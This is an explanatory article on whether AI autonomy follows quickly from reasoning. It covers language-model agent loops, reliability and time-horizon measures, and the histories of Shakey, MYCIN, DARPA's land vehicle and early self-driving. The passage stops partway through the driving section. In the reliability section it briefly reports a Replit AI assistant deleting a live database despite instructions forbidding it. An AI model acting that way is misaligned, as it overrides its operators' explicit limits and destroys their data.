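# The belief that AI autonomy follows quickly once machines can reason

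## What the belief claims about reasoning and autonomy

The belief that AI autonomy follows quickly once machines can reason is a forecast that a computer system able to work out correct answers and plans will soon be able to carry out long pieces of work unsupervised. Researchers have made such predictions since the 1950s. The most recent ones concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from large amounts of text to produce text of their own. Estimates of when AI could take over whole jobs, and of what harm it could do unsupervised, usually depend on some view of how close good reasoning brings a machine to acting alone.

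Reasoning here means working out a correct answer or plan from given information, without having to carry it out. Autonomy means completing a task in a real or realistic setting without a person stepping in. The two can differ greatly in ordinary office work.

### Moving a database overnight

Suppose a company wants to move about 400,000 customer records from an old database system to a new one. An engineer gives a language model descriptions of both systems and asks for a plan. The model's plan is to stop new entries at midnight, copy the records out, convert them to the new format, load them in 400 batches, compare the totals, and switch the staff over before eight in the morning. A second engineer checks the plan against the same descriptions and finds nothing wrong. Writing this plan is reasoning, and the model has done everything that reasoning requires.

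Suppose that everybody goes home and an AI system has to carry out the plan. At one o'clock the loading tool times out in the middle of batch 212, and the error message doesn't show whether the records were loaded. Loading the batch again may create a thousand duplicate customers and moving on may lose a thousand, so the system has to check the new database. At two it reaches a column labelled "last contact" that actually holds the dates on which customers withdrew their permission for marketing. The column loads without an error because the values are valid dates. Unless the system notices something odd in the data and investigates, the company will learn of the mistake weeks later from its customers. At four, with half the records moved, the plan turns out to be wrong. It provides for one account per customer, but many business customers share accounts, and the new database rejects them.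 The system has four hours to decide whether to redesign the conversion or undo the night's work and leave a note.

An engineer woken by phone could settle the matter in minutes, but that would be an intervention, meaning that a person corrects, redirects or rescues the system during the task, and the run would no longer count as autonomous. Timaite and Castelle's *Agents without Agency* objects to treating agency as a quantity that a model possesses. It argues that people attribute agency to one another, and to machines, in particular social settings. That objection mostly doesn't apply to autonomy as defined here, which depends on whether anyone had to step in and whether the database worked in the morning.

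### How a language-model agent runs

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs to be part of an agent, an AI system that works in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic defined agents at a conference as "models using tools in a loop" (Willison, 2025). The tools are ordinary programs, such as one that searches the web or one that runs a command on a computer. Engineers use the term scaffold or harness for the software around the model, which supplies the tools, the memory and the loop.

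*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps followed by Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The scaffold first assembles a prompt, a text containing general instructions, a list of the available tools, facts about the computer the agent is working on, and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final message or a request to use a tool. The scaffold runs any requested tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the prompt back to the model. In the database example, the model might request a count of the records in the new system, receive the number, and request batch 212 on the next pass. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool request, which ends the run whether or not the database is in good order.

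Codex sends the whole history with every request, so the prompt grows through the night. A model's context window limits how much text it can take in and produce in one pass, and Bolin points out that an agent making hundreds of tool calls may exhaust it. Codex therefore compacts the history once it passes a certain length, replacing it with a shorter version. If that version omits the fact that batch 212 went in twice, the agent will have no record of it at five in the morning, unless it wrote the fact to a file and checks that file.

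The loop is simple and appeared early in language-model research. *ReAct* (Yao and Cao, 2022) proposed combining written reasoning with actions, because a model reasoning from its prompt alone has no contact with the outside world. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the sequence of steps in advance and calls on the model at set points. A workflow for the migration would follow the engineer's plan exactly and would have no way to handle the shared accounts. An agent can change course, but it costs more to run, and its errors can build on one another.

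How well an agent does depends on the scaffold as well as the model. While building a programming agent, engineers at Anthropic found that the model made mistakes with file locations after it had moved to a different folder. They changed the tool to accept only full file paths, and the mistakes stopped without any change to the model. *Build an Autonomous Agent Using This Simple Recipe!*, by the computer scientist and AI teacher Andrew Ng, shows that a few lines of code are now enough to build a "highly autonomous, moderately capable, and highly unreliable agent". Ng adds that practical agents need much more scaffolding, though less as models improve. By "autonomous" he means that the agent decides for itself what to do, whereas a stricter definition would also require it to finish the job.

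### How models learn to reason

Developers train models to reason by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which are tasks whose success a program can test quickly. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program checks each result, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or running tests on code. Training then makes the approaches that ended in correct results more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, explains that nobody has to show the model the right path, because checking the result of each attempt is enough.

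*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of AI for programming, credits the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with showing that long chains of good mathematical reasoning can come from this signal alone. The method is harder to use on judgement-heavy work, where only a knowledgeable person can assess the quality or the quality becomes clear only later. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives choosing a new research direction as an example. Part of the overnight migration is easy to check, since a program can compare the record totals in a second, but the mix-up over marketing permission may stay hidden for weeks.

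### Reliability, error recovery, persistence and time horizon

Anyone who leaves an agent alone with a database needs it to be reliable, recover from errors and keep working at its task. Each of these is easy to confuse with something simpler to measure.

Reliability means succeeding consistently, across repeated runs and changed conditions. Two agents can have the same average accuracy but differ in reliability. If each succeeds in half of its attempts at a set of 100 tasks, one might complete the same 50 tasks every time and always fail the rest, while the other has an even chance on every task. A company could safely give 50 tasks to the first agent and none to the second. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a measure that distinguishes them. They run each task several times, take the share *p* of runs that succeed, compute (2*p*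 − 1)², and average the result over all tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0. An agent that failed every task every time would also score 1, so reliability requires success as well as this kind of consistency.

Rabanser and colleagues use a different test for changed conditions. They inject faults such as tool timeouts, or make changes to the agent's surroundings that should not matter, such as reordering the fields in a record. They then divide the agent's accuracy under the disturbance by its accuracy without it, so an agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. They also object that an average treats all failures alike, whether the agent misformats a report or deletes files. One of their examples is an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

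A related quantity, step accuracy, is the probability that an agent gets a single step of a task right. It matters because a long task offers many chances to go wrong. The damage from a wrong step depends on error recovery, which means noticing one's own mistake and repairing its effects before the task fails. An agent that avoided the error in the "last contact" column would have worked out what the dates were before loading them. An agent that recovered from it would have loaded them, noticed an hour later that customers with recent orders had no recent contact, and corrected the column. Avoiding errors and recovering from them are separate skills, and an agent can be good at one and poor at the other. An agent that makes few mistakes but never notices them may be more dangerous to leave alone than one that makes more but corrects them, since its final message will contain no sign of the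 mistakes.

Persistence is keeping to a goal, and remembering what has been done and learned, over long stretches of work. A program that runs for a week is not necessarily persistent, because it may be repeating the same small task. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, makes a similar distinction in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long task is more like repairing a complicated system in which each fix exposes a new fault that only somebody who remembers the earlier fixes can understand.

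METR measures agents by their time horizon, which is the length of task, counted in the time a human expert needs, at which an agent succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR estimates it from the agent's success rate on tasks that people have also been timed doing. METR says the time horizon is not the number of hours an agent can work alone, though people often read it that way. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. A migration that would take an engineer eight hours counts as an eight-hour task even if the agent finishes it in one.

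A 50% horizon of eight hours also doesn't mean that a company can hand over its eight-hour tasks. The 50% is an average, and a model's success rate can vary widely even among tasks close to its horizon. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and gave varying results on the rest. One of the researchers behind the measure also writes that some work, where failure is costly and results are hard to check, is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more (METR, 2026), and this probably includes work on a customer database.

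### The belief as an argument

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put the belief in a sentence in September 2024. OpenAI had just released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering, and had described a ladder of five levels: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and whole organisations. As Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024) reports, Altman said that o1 was taking the company to the beginning of level two, and that the most exciting thing about level two was that "it enables level three relatively quickly". Altman gave little of the reasoning behind this. Set out in full, it would run roughly as follows:

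1. Reasoning is the hard part of intelligence.
2. Acting is reasoning plus tools and a loop.
3. The errors that remain shrink as reasoning improves.
4. So reliable autonomy follows quickly and needs no new breakthrough.

This is a reconstruction, and people whose remarks support one step may not accept the whole. Altman's comment that "what we really wanted was systems that could reason", quoted in Maginative's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path*, supports the idea that reasoning is the hard part. It shows where OpenAI put its effort, though he doesn't quite say that everything else is easy. Moran's definition comes very close to the claim that acting is reasoning plus tools and a loop. But it describes how engineers build agents, and one can accept it while doubting that such an agent will work through the night without failing.

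Some measurements support the claim about shrinking errors. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use, all of which improved over the same years. They also read failed runs by two OpenAI models. In 12 of its 31 failures, the older model, GPT-4, kept repeating an action that did not work, while o1 did so in only 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, against 8 for GPT-4. The comparison is rough because o1 could do more of the tasks, so its failures came from harder ones.

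The belief holds that autonomy needs no new breakthrough. In *The Second Half*, Shunyu Yao, one of the two researchers who described ReAct, argues that reinforcement learning "finally generalizes", so a single recipe built on language and reasoning now works for a wide range of tasks.

The steps above do not support the word "quickly" in the conclusion. Errors might become rarer with every improvement in reasoning and still take twenty years to become rare enough for unattended work. Concluding that autonomy will follow quickly requires a further assumption about the rate of improvement, and people who share the belief differ a good deal over how much of that assumption they accept.

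### A strong and a weak version

The strong version of the belief is that reliable autonomy arrives within a year or two of good reasoning, with no new problems arising in between. The weak version is that the same methods will eventually produce it, however long the remaining errors take to reduce.

The strong version would be in doubt if models had reasoned at expert level in some line of work for two years and agents there still needed regular intervention. It would also be in doubt if some type of failure stayed as common while reasoning improved, for instance if agents wrote faultless migration plans but kept losing track of them. The test needs a starting date, because without one the forecast cannot be proved wrong. The two years ended in September 2026 if counted from Altman's remarks about o1, but they end later, and on a different date for each field, if counted from when models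 match experts at reasoning in that field.

A recent forecast comes close to the strong version. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, an AI company will probably reach the point where it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They moved their forecast earlier after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, largely because of AI. The date fits the strong version, but the forecast doesn't rule out new problems, since research sped up by AI could solve them as they appear.

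"Eventually" sets no deadline, so the weak version is harder to test. It would become much less plausible if reasoning kept improving over several generations of models while reliability, error recovery or persistence did not. It would be false if reliable autonomy came only after someone added a different kind of method. Better scaffolds, longer context windows and more practice tasks plainly would not count as a different kind, but a way for a model to keep learning from its own work after release, as a new employee does, may well count. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who has since moved to shorter timelines, noted that AI companies were paying for practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that this training was pointless if models would soon learn on the job,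 and that if they would not, AI with the general abilities of a person was not close. If unattended work turns out to require learning on the job, and that takes a new method, the weak version will be wrong even if autonomous agents arrive.

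## Planning programs and expert systems, 1957 to 1990

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made some of the earliest predictions of this kind, soon after writing the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in symbolic logic. Simon presented them at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, and the talk was published as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). They expected that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics took seriously. They also made a broader prediction, with no date more specific than "a visible future", that the range of problems machines could handle would become "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". In the same talk, they conceded that computers had so far dealt mainly with well-structured problems (excerpted in Conversable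 Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020).

None of those ten-year predictions required a machine to complete a job in the world without help, but they were still too optimistic. No computer beat the world chess champion until 1997, thirty years after the deadline. Even leaving autonomy aside, Simon and Newell had overestimated how quickly machine reasoning would advance.

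Simon's best-known forecast was that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually cite Simon's *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965) for it, but Muehlhauser (2016), reviewing old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980. Muehlhauser also notes that Simon distinguished what machines would be able to do from what it would be economical to have them do. Simon thought people would keep their greatest advantage in jobs with "relatively rough" surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in face-to-face service. He was right about where machines would have the least to offer, but the forecast failed because no machine in 1980 could do most human jobs at any price.

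Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in a 1967 textbook on the theory of computation that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". This was again a claim about intellect, but a later quotation extended it to action. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), published in *Life* magazine on 20 November 1970, quoted Minsky as promising, in three to eight years, a machine with average human intelligence that could follow Shakespeare and also "grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke". According to Darrach, other researchers expected it to take fifteen years.

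Minsky denied having said it, wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and was still calling the quotation "made up" in an interview published in 1997. There are good reasons to believe him. Bertram Raphael, who helped lead the robot project Darrach had come to see, said that the team was changing computers during the visit and never demonstrated anything, although the article describes the robot rolling from office to office. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". The quotation is too doubtful to count as a failed forecast. Computer scientists were also divided about how soon human-level machines would arrive. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, cited by Muehlhauser, 27% expected them within twenty years and 42% thought they would take more than fifty.

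### How Shakey planned and acted

The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) built and ran the robot Shakey from 1966 to 1972. Shakey was an electronics rack on wheels with a television camera, a range-finder, touch sensors and a bar for pushing things. A computer in another room controlled it by radio. The project's stated purpose was autonomy, which its first report, reprinted in *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), described as enabling a machine "to function independently in realistic environments".

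The software kept a model of the rooms as a list of statements in formal logic, about 170 of them by 1971. One statement might put the robot in room 1 and another might record that a certain door joins rooms 1 and 2. A program called STRIPS used the model to plan. STRIPS had a description of each action the robot could take, consisting of the preconditions that must hold before the action, a delete list of statements that stop being true, and an add list of statements that become true. Nilsson's compilation works through a case in which the robot is in room 1, a box is in room 2, and the goal is to have a box in room 1. Two actions are available:

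| Action | Preconditions | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go through door *d* from room *x* to room *y* | The robot is in *x*; *d* connects *x* to *y* | The robot's old location | The robot is in *y* |
| Push box *b* through door *d* from room *x* to room *y* | The robot and *b* are in *x*; *d* connects *x* to *y* | The old locations of the robot and *b* | The robot and *b* are in *y* |

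STRIPS first tries to prove from the model that a box is already in room 1, and fails. It then looks for an action whose add list would let the proof go through, and finds the action of pushing the box into room 1. The preconditions of that push become the new goal. The box is already in room 2 and the door is there, but the robot is in the wrong room. So STRIPS looks for an action that would put the robot in room 2, and finds the first action in the table, whose preconditions all hold. It applies the two actions to the model in order, removing and adding statements as each action specifies, and proves the goal from the updated model. The plan is to go through the door and push the box back.

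This reasoning is correct, but it proves only that the plan works in the model. If someone has shut the door, the plan remains valid because neither action mentions whether a door is open, and the robot rolls into the door. SRI's fuller version of the actions did require an unblocked doorway, but that helps only if the model is up to date. The plan can also fail if somebody has moved a box, or if the wheels have slipped and the robot is a foot from its position in the model.

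*Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017), a retrospective written partly by members of the project, describes a "chasm" between a planner that only has to print its plan and a robot that has to carry it out. SRI addressed this with a second program, PLANEX, which supervised execution. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) explains that, for each point in a plan, PLANEX works out the smallest set of statements that must be true for the rest of the plan to succeed. In the box example, before the first step, the robot must be in room 1 and the box in room 2, with a door between the rooms. Before the push, the robot and the box must both be in room 2, with the same door between the rooms. At the end, the box must be in room 1.

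After every action, PLANEX tests these sets of statements, working backwards from the end of the plan, and carries out the step that follows the first set it finds to hold. If the robot got stuck in the doorway and is still in room 1, only the earliest set holds, and PLANEX repeats the first step. If a visitor has carried the box into room 1, the final set holds and the job is over. If the visitor took the box to room 3, no set holds, and PLANEX calls STRIPS to make a new plan. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) stored the steps and sets in a "triangle table", with a column for the statements each action adds and a row for the statements the next action needs. With this layout, the program can check a statement once even when several steps depend on it. Plans can also be reused, because the table can hold blanks in place of particular rooms and boxes.

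In an experiment filmed more than fifty years ago, the robot Shakey had to block a doorway with a particular box. Its route ran through a room the researchers called the mystery room, and they put an extra box in front of the door it was heading for. The vision software detected the obstruction, measured the new box and added it to the model. PLANEX then recovered from the error by reusing the same plan with a different door and room, and Shakey went round and blocked the doorway.

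The experiment also made recovery easier than it would have been elsewhere. The model listed only the mystery room's contents as unknown, so that was the only room where the software allowed for surprises and photographed the way ahead. PLANEX checks statements in the model, so if the sensors miss an error, every test still passes and PLANEX cannot respond.

SRI's engineers had to simplify Shakey's surroundings a great deal so that it could detect objects. They painted the blocks a uniform red, grey or white so that the camera could find their edges. They had also tried black, but it reflected too little light for the range-finder. They chose floor tiles without visible markings and put dark moulding at the foot of light walls, and the evenly spaced ceiling lights left almost no shadows. Even then, at steep camera angles the obstacle-detection program wrongly detected the texture of the tiles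 as an obstacle. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, guesses in the retrospective that Shakey travelled less than a kilometre in total. Peter Hart, one of its builders, writes there that the robot fell short of the project's original aims, and that the project ended in 1972 because funding had moved elsewhere.

### MYCIN and the expert systems

Much of the money went to programs that used specialist knowledge and did not control a robot. An expert system stores a human specialist's knowledge as a large set of if-then rules. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford developed in the 1970s, had around 500 rules for diagnosing blood infections and meningitis and choosing antibiotics. A typical rule used the kind of infection, the site of the culture and the bacteria's likely route into the body to infer, with a stated degree of confidence, that a certain organism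 was present. The program started with the question of what to prescribe, worked backwards through the rules to find what information it needed, and asked the doctor for it.

Victor Yu and colleagues published a test of MYCIN's prescriptions in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1979. For each of ten difficult meningitis cases, they collected ten prescriptions: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had received, and one each from five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student. Eight outside specialists judged every prescription without knowing its source. They found MYCIN's acceptable in 65% of their judgements, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the five faculty members and 30% for the student.

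With eight judges and ten cases, MYCIN received 52 favourable judgements and the best specialist received 50, a negligible difference. The finding that it performed about as well as the specialists is harder to dismiss. The low scores for both MYCIN and the specialists also show how much the judges disagreed about good treatment. But the test measured only reasoning from given information, because each case reached the program as a written summary after somebody else had examined the patient and decided which facts mattered.

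MYCIN never entered routine use, mainly for reasons other than the quality of its prescriptions. It had no connection to hospital records, so a doctor had to type in the answers to its questions, and a session could take half an hour or more. It covered only a few kinds of infection and ran on a large research computer that few hospitals could have matched. It was also unclear who would be responsible for a bad prescription. Its developers had designed it to advise a doctor, so it would not have been autonomous even in routine use.

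Companies did put other expert systems to use. Muehlhauser quotes a standard AI textbook on R1, which configured orders for new computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. DuPont had 100 such systems in use. Configuring a computer order suits an expert system because the parts are already listed and the rules for fitting them together are known, so the program doesn't have to find the parts with a camera. Muehlhauser thinks the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about useful narrow programs like these, and that few people were predicting general intelligence. However, at least one large customer wanted an expert system that could drive a vehicle.

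### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, published a plan called *Strategic Computing* in October 1983, two years after Japan announced a national programme to build intelligent computers. The plan was to use advances in chips, parallel computers, vision and expert systems in a handful of military applications, and DARPA spent about a billion dollars on the work over the following decade. One application, the Autonomous Land Vehicle, was meant to drive cross-country by itself at up to 60 kilometres an hour.

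The plan gave an expert system the job of choosing the route, getting round unexpected obstacles, working out the vehicle's position and issuing commands for steering and speed. Scaling up from laboratory experiments, the plan estimated that this would take about 6,500 rules, applied at 7,000 rules a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and managed 50 to 100 a second, so the plan called for roughly three times as many rules, running about a hundred times as fast. By the plan's figures, the separate vision system needed a larger advance than the expert system did. Turning camera images into a description of the surroundings would require 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, when the most powerful conventional computers managed 30 to 40 million.

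Alex Roland and Philip Shiman describe the trials in their history *Strategic Computing* (2002). The contractor, Martin Marietta, built an eight-wheeled vehicle and tested it on a road near Denver. In May 1985 it followed the road for about a kilometre at around 3 kilometres an hour. By late 1987 it could cover a course of about 4.5 kilometres at an average of about 14 kilometres an hour and a top speed of about 21. That year a team from Hughes also had it navigate about 600 metres of rough ground at walking pace. This was real progress in under three years, but it was still well short of 60 kilometres an hour across open country.

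Most of the trouble was in finding the road. The vision software looked for the boundary between pavement and dirt, so mud that other vehicles had tracked onto the pavement misled it. Shadows, patches of fresh asphalt, and low autumn sun glinting off the stones in the tarmac also caused errors. Software that worked one day could fail the next on the same stretch of road. An expert system with 6,500 rules would not have helped, because its rules would have worked from the same wrong description of where the road was. Nobody put a system of that size and speed in charge of the vehicle.

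Roland and Shiman give several reasons why DARPA ended the project in 1988. Public demonstrations on a fixed schedule had pushed the engineers towards making one vehicle work on one road, and university researchers complained that the demonstrations were crowding out research. The army wanted something it could use sooner. Budgets had also tightened. Jacob Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, doubted that AI was ready to repay large investments, and he cut its funding heavily. Strategic Computing moved towards fast parallel machines, where progress was easier to show. Some of these reasons have little to do with whether the vehicle could eventually have worked.

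### How good the reasoning was

Shakey bears most directly on one of the four steps in the argument for fast autonomy, the claim that acting is reasoning plus tools and a loop. SRI built all of those parts. PLANEX followed soon after STRIPS, and descriptions of both appeared in 1971. The combination worked in the prepared rooms, but outside them the robot had no dependable way of getting true statements into its model. The land vehicle had the same problem despite a larger budget. The claim survives if vision counts as one of the tools, since both machines then merely had a bad tool. But the roboticists Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks went on to argue that making sense of a scene is itself most of the work, and if so, the claim left out the hard part.

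The land vehicle also bears on the claim that errors shrink as reasoning improves, since better route planning would not have prevented the errors caused by shadows. MYCIN tests whether reasoning is the hard part. The typing it required and its missing connection to the records proved harder to overcome than choosing the drug, though this reflects the hospitals and computers of 1979 as much as the nature of intelligence.

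The programs mostly reasoned well only within limits that people had set for them. When the SRI team let STRIPS reuse a plan for pushing two objects, it could conclude that one object would end up in two places at once, so the team had to change how the program deleted statements. In 1984 the computer scientist John McCarthy described what happened when someone told MYCIN about a patient with cholera. The program recommended two weeks of tetracycline, which would have killed the bacteria, but the patient would have died of dehydration long before the course was finished, and none of its rules covered this. Newell spent much of his later career working on what the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997) call the "limitations and inflexibilities" of programs such as the Logic Theorist.

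The belief concerns only machines that can reason in a general way. If these machines could not, their failures are much weaker evidence against it than they look. But anyone who defends the belief this way still has to judge when machines can reason well. Simon and Minsky were experts, and they took theorem proving and game playing as signs that general reasoning was close. Anyone who now says when good reasoning will arrive, or that it already has, needs evidence from problems that nobody has simplified beforehand, which neither the painted blocks nor the ten written cases could provide.

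## Robots, driverless cars and the case that acting is harder than reasoning

Shakey and the Autonomous Land Vehicle could plan a route much more easily than they could find out what was in front of them. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought this trouble was general and explained it in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He observed that computers reach an adult's level on intelligence tests or at checkers fairly easily, while the perception and mobility of a one-year-old are difficult or impossible to give them. People now call this Moravec's paradox. His explanation runs roughly as follows:

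1. Natural selection has been refining perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years.
2. Abstract reasoning is very recent. Moravec guessed that it was less than 100,000 years old.
3. The longer selection works on an ability, the more elaborate the machinery behind it becomes.
4. Engineers who want a machine with that ability have to build something comparably elaborate.
5. So perception and movement are harder to engineer than reasoning.

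Few people would dispute the first two premises, so the argument depends on the third and fourth. Moravec also offered an explanation for why most people expect the opposite. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) quotes him calling deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", effective only because much older and mostly unconscious knowledge supports it. People notice the effort of choosing a chess move but not of seeing the board. Herbert Simon made this mistake openly when he said that everything of interest in cognition takes longer than a tenth of a second, about the time it takes to recognise one's mother. Anyone who believes that will study reasoning about things that somebody else has already perceived, as the builders of MYCIN did.

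Moravec thought the gap was temporary. He attributed much of it to a lack of computing power, and expected a personal computer to match the power of a human brain by about 2030.

### Brooks and the robots without plans

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Rodney Brooks, who ran the mobile robot group at MIT, listed when different kinds of creature evolved. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, fish 550 million years ago, mammals 250 million and humans 2.5 million. Writing is less than 5,000 years old. He concluded that problem solving, language, expert knowledge and reason are "all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". He was referring to the ability to move around in a changing environment and sense enough of it to survive and reproduce.

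Moravec concluded that acting is harder than reasoning, which would still allow engineers to build the two separately. Brooks also argued that reasoning depends on acting. He thought that if a reasoning program were built first, its symbols wouldn't match its sensors and motors, and somebody would have to start again from the bottom. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), he compared AI researchers to engineers of the 1890s who spend a few hours in the cabin of a Boeing 747 and then go home to copy the seats and windows.

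Unlike Shakey, Brooks's robots kept no list of statements about the rooms around them, so they had none to correct when somebody moved a box. Brooks held that the world is its own best model, provided a robot senses it often enough. One of his robots, Allen, had three layers of control. The first treated every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, stronger the closer the object was, and used the sum of these forces to set its direction. The second made the robot head off in a random direction about every ten seconds. The third picked out distant places and steered towards them, correcting course whenever the lower layers had pushed the robot aside.

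Brooks showed that a robot could move about safely without a planner, but not that reasoning would come easily afterwards. Two of his other robots, Tom and Jerry, ran three layers of this kind on a single chip with 256 logic gates. This was possible because they had so little to recognise, and could avoid a chair without being able to tell it from a box.

### Objections to the evolutionary argument

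Brooks himself raised the objection that evolution sped up once animals had symbols, so perhaps symbols were the key invention and AI researchers can start from there. He replied that robots built around symbols performed worse than his own. That was a fair reply in 1990, but it applied only to robots. Language models later learned to reason from text alone, without sensors or a body, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that reasoning has to be built on top of acting. A defender can answer that people with bodies wrote the text, so the models' reasoning is still grounded in physical experience. This answer saves the theory but removes most of its practical force, since the defender has to accept that engineers can get good reasoning without first building a creature.

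Another objection is that the paradox may reflect which tasks researchers chose to study. They rarely write papers about tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as arithmetic, or hard for both, such as predicting next year's wars. They focus on surprising cases, such as a machine that can play chess but can't pick up the pieces. Yet many reasoning tasks are hard for machines, and many sensing tasks, such as reading a barcode or holding a room at 20 degrees, are easy for them. Allen Newell had already called the contrast a myth in a 1983 chapter on the history of AI. Nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of human tasks, so it hasn't been shown to hold in general.

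Evolutionary age is also a weak guide to how hard something is to engineer. By Brooks's dates, nearly three billion years passed between the first cells and the first fish, so most of evolution's time went into things other than perception and reasoning. If the time evolution took measured difficulty, photosynthesis would be harder to imitate than sight, yet engineers made working solar cells decades before computers could reliably recognise a cat. Premise 4 fails in such cases because engineers may reach the same result by other means. A reasoning ability may also be recent because it needed a large brain first, in which case its recency would be weak evidence of how complicated it was to add.

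For language-model agents, the most important objection is that they don't need legs or eyes. They receive database output and web pages as text, which is the form they handle best. If perception and movement were the only difficulties, an agent working on a computer would avoid them. The overnight migration suggests there are others, since the "last contact" column was legible and the difficulty was in realising what the dates meant. Whether that counts as perception or reasoning depends partly on how the words are defined, but the paradox as Moravec stated it doesn't predict the failure.

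### Why forecasts of AI run early

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation, coined the term "first-step fallacy" for the habit of treating an early success as proof that the goal is within reach. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012) that someone who climbs a hill has no assurance of reaching the sky by continuing. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

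This is a good objection to the forecasts Simon based on the Logic Theorist. It is weaker against a trend measured over many steps, which at least shows that progress has continued, although something may still block it later. Dreyfus went further and claimed there was no reason to think researchers were making any progress towards AI. The fallacy doesn't establish that, because being unable to tell whether early successes lead to AI doesn't justify concluding that they don't.

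Mitchell describes four fallacies behind early forecasts. The first, which Bar-Hillel identified, is to assume that narrow successes lie on a continuous path to general intelligence. The second, which Moravec also disputed, is to assume that what people find easy will be easy for machines. Her example is Andrew Ng's 2016 remark that AI could probably soon automate any mental task a typical person does with less than a second of thought, a category that includes almost everything a driver does.

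Her third fallacy is using what the computer scientist Drew McDermott called wishful mnemonics, names such as "understand" or "goal" that imply a program does more than anyone has shown. The name of a test can also mislead, because a program can beat people at a "reading comprehension" benchmark without reading as well as they do. The fourth is assuming that intelligence is all in the brain and would work just as well without a body, emotions or a social life. Her fourth point is the most disputed, and the progress of language models since 2021 is evidence against at least the stronger forms of the claim that intelligence depends on these things.

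These fallacies explain why forecasters lean towards optimism, but not how large their errors are. Mitchell opened by naming self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as technologies that had turned out much harder to develop than expected. OpenAI released ChatGPT about a year and a half later, and driverless taxis have since spread to many cities. Robots that can do general housework are the least advanced of the three. Moravec would have predicted roughly that order. A reader who took the chapter as a reason to expect little progress soon would have been wrong about conversation within two years.

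### From 98% in 1995 to no driver in 2020

Driving is a good test of the argument because it requires so little movement. A car has a steering wheel, an accelerator and a brake, and engineers could already control all three by computer in the 1980s. Planning a route was also easy. The obstacles to self-driving were perceiving the road, predicting what other people would do, and deciding how to respond.

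In July 1995 Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan that steered itself for 98.2% of the 2,849 miles. The researchers worked the accelerator and brake. The steering program, RALPH, converted the camera's picture of the road ahead into a view from above. It then tested several possible curves, shifting the rows of the picture sideways to straighten each one. Lane markings, tyre tracks and oil stains line up as straight stripes when the curve is right, so the program chose the curve that gave the sharpest stripes and steered to follow it. The method needed no map and could adapt to a new road surface within seconds.

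The 98% figure overstates how close RALPH was to driving by itself. A person had to steer for the remaining 2%, about 52 miles, and RALPH did not handle traffic lights, junctions or pedestrians.

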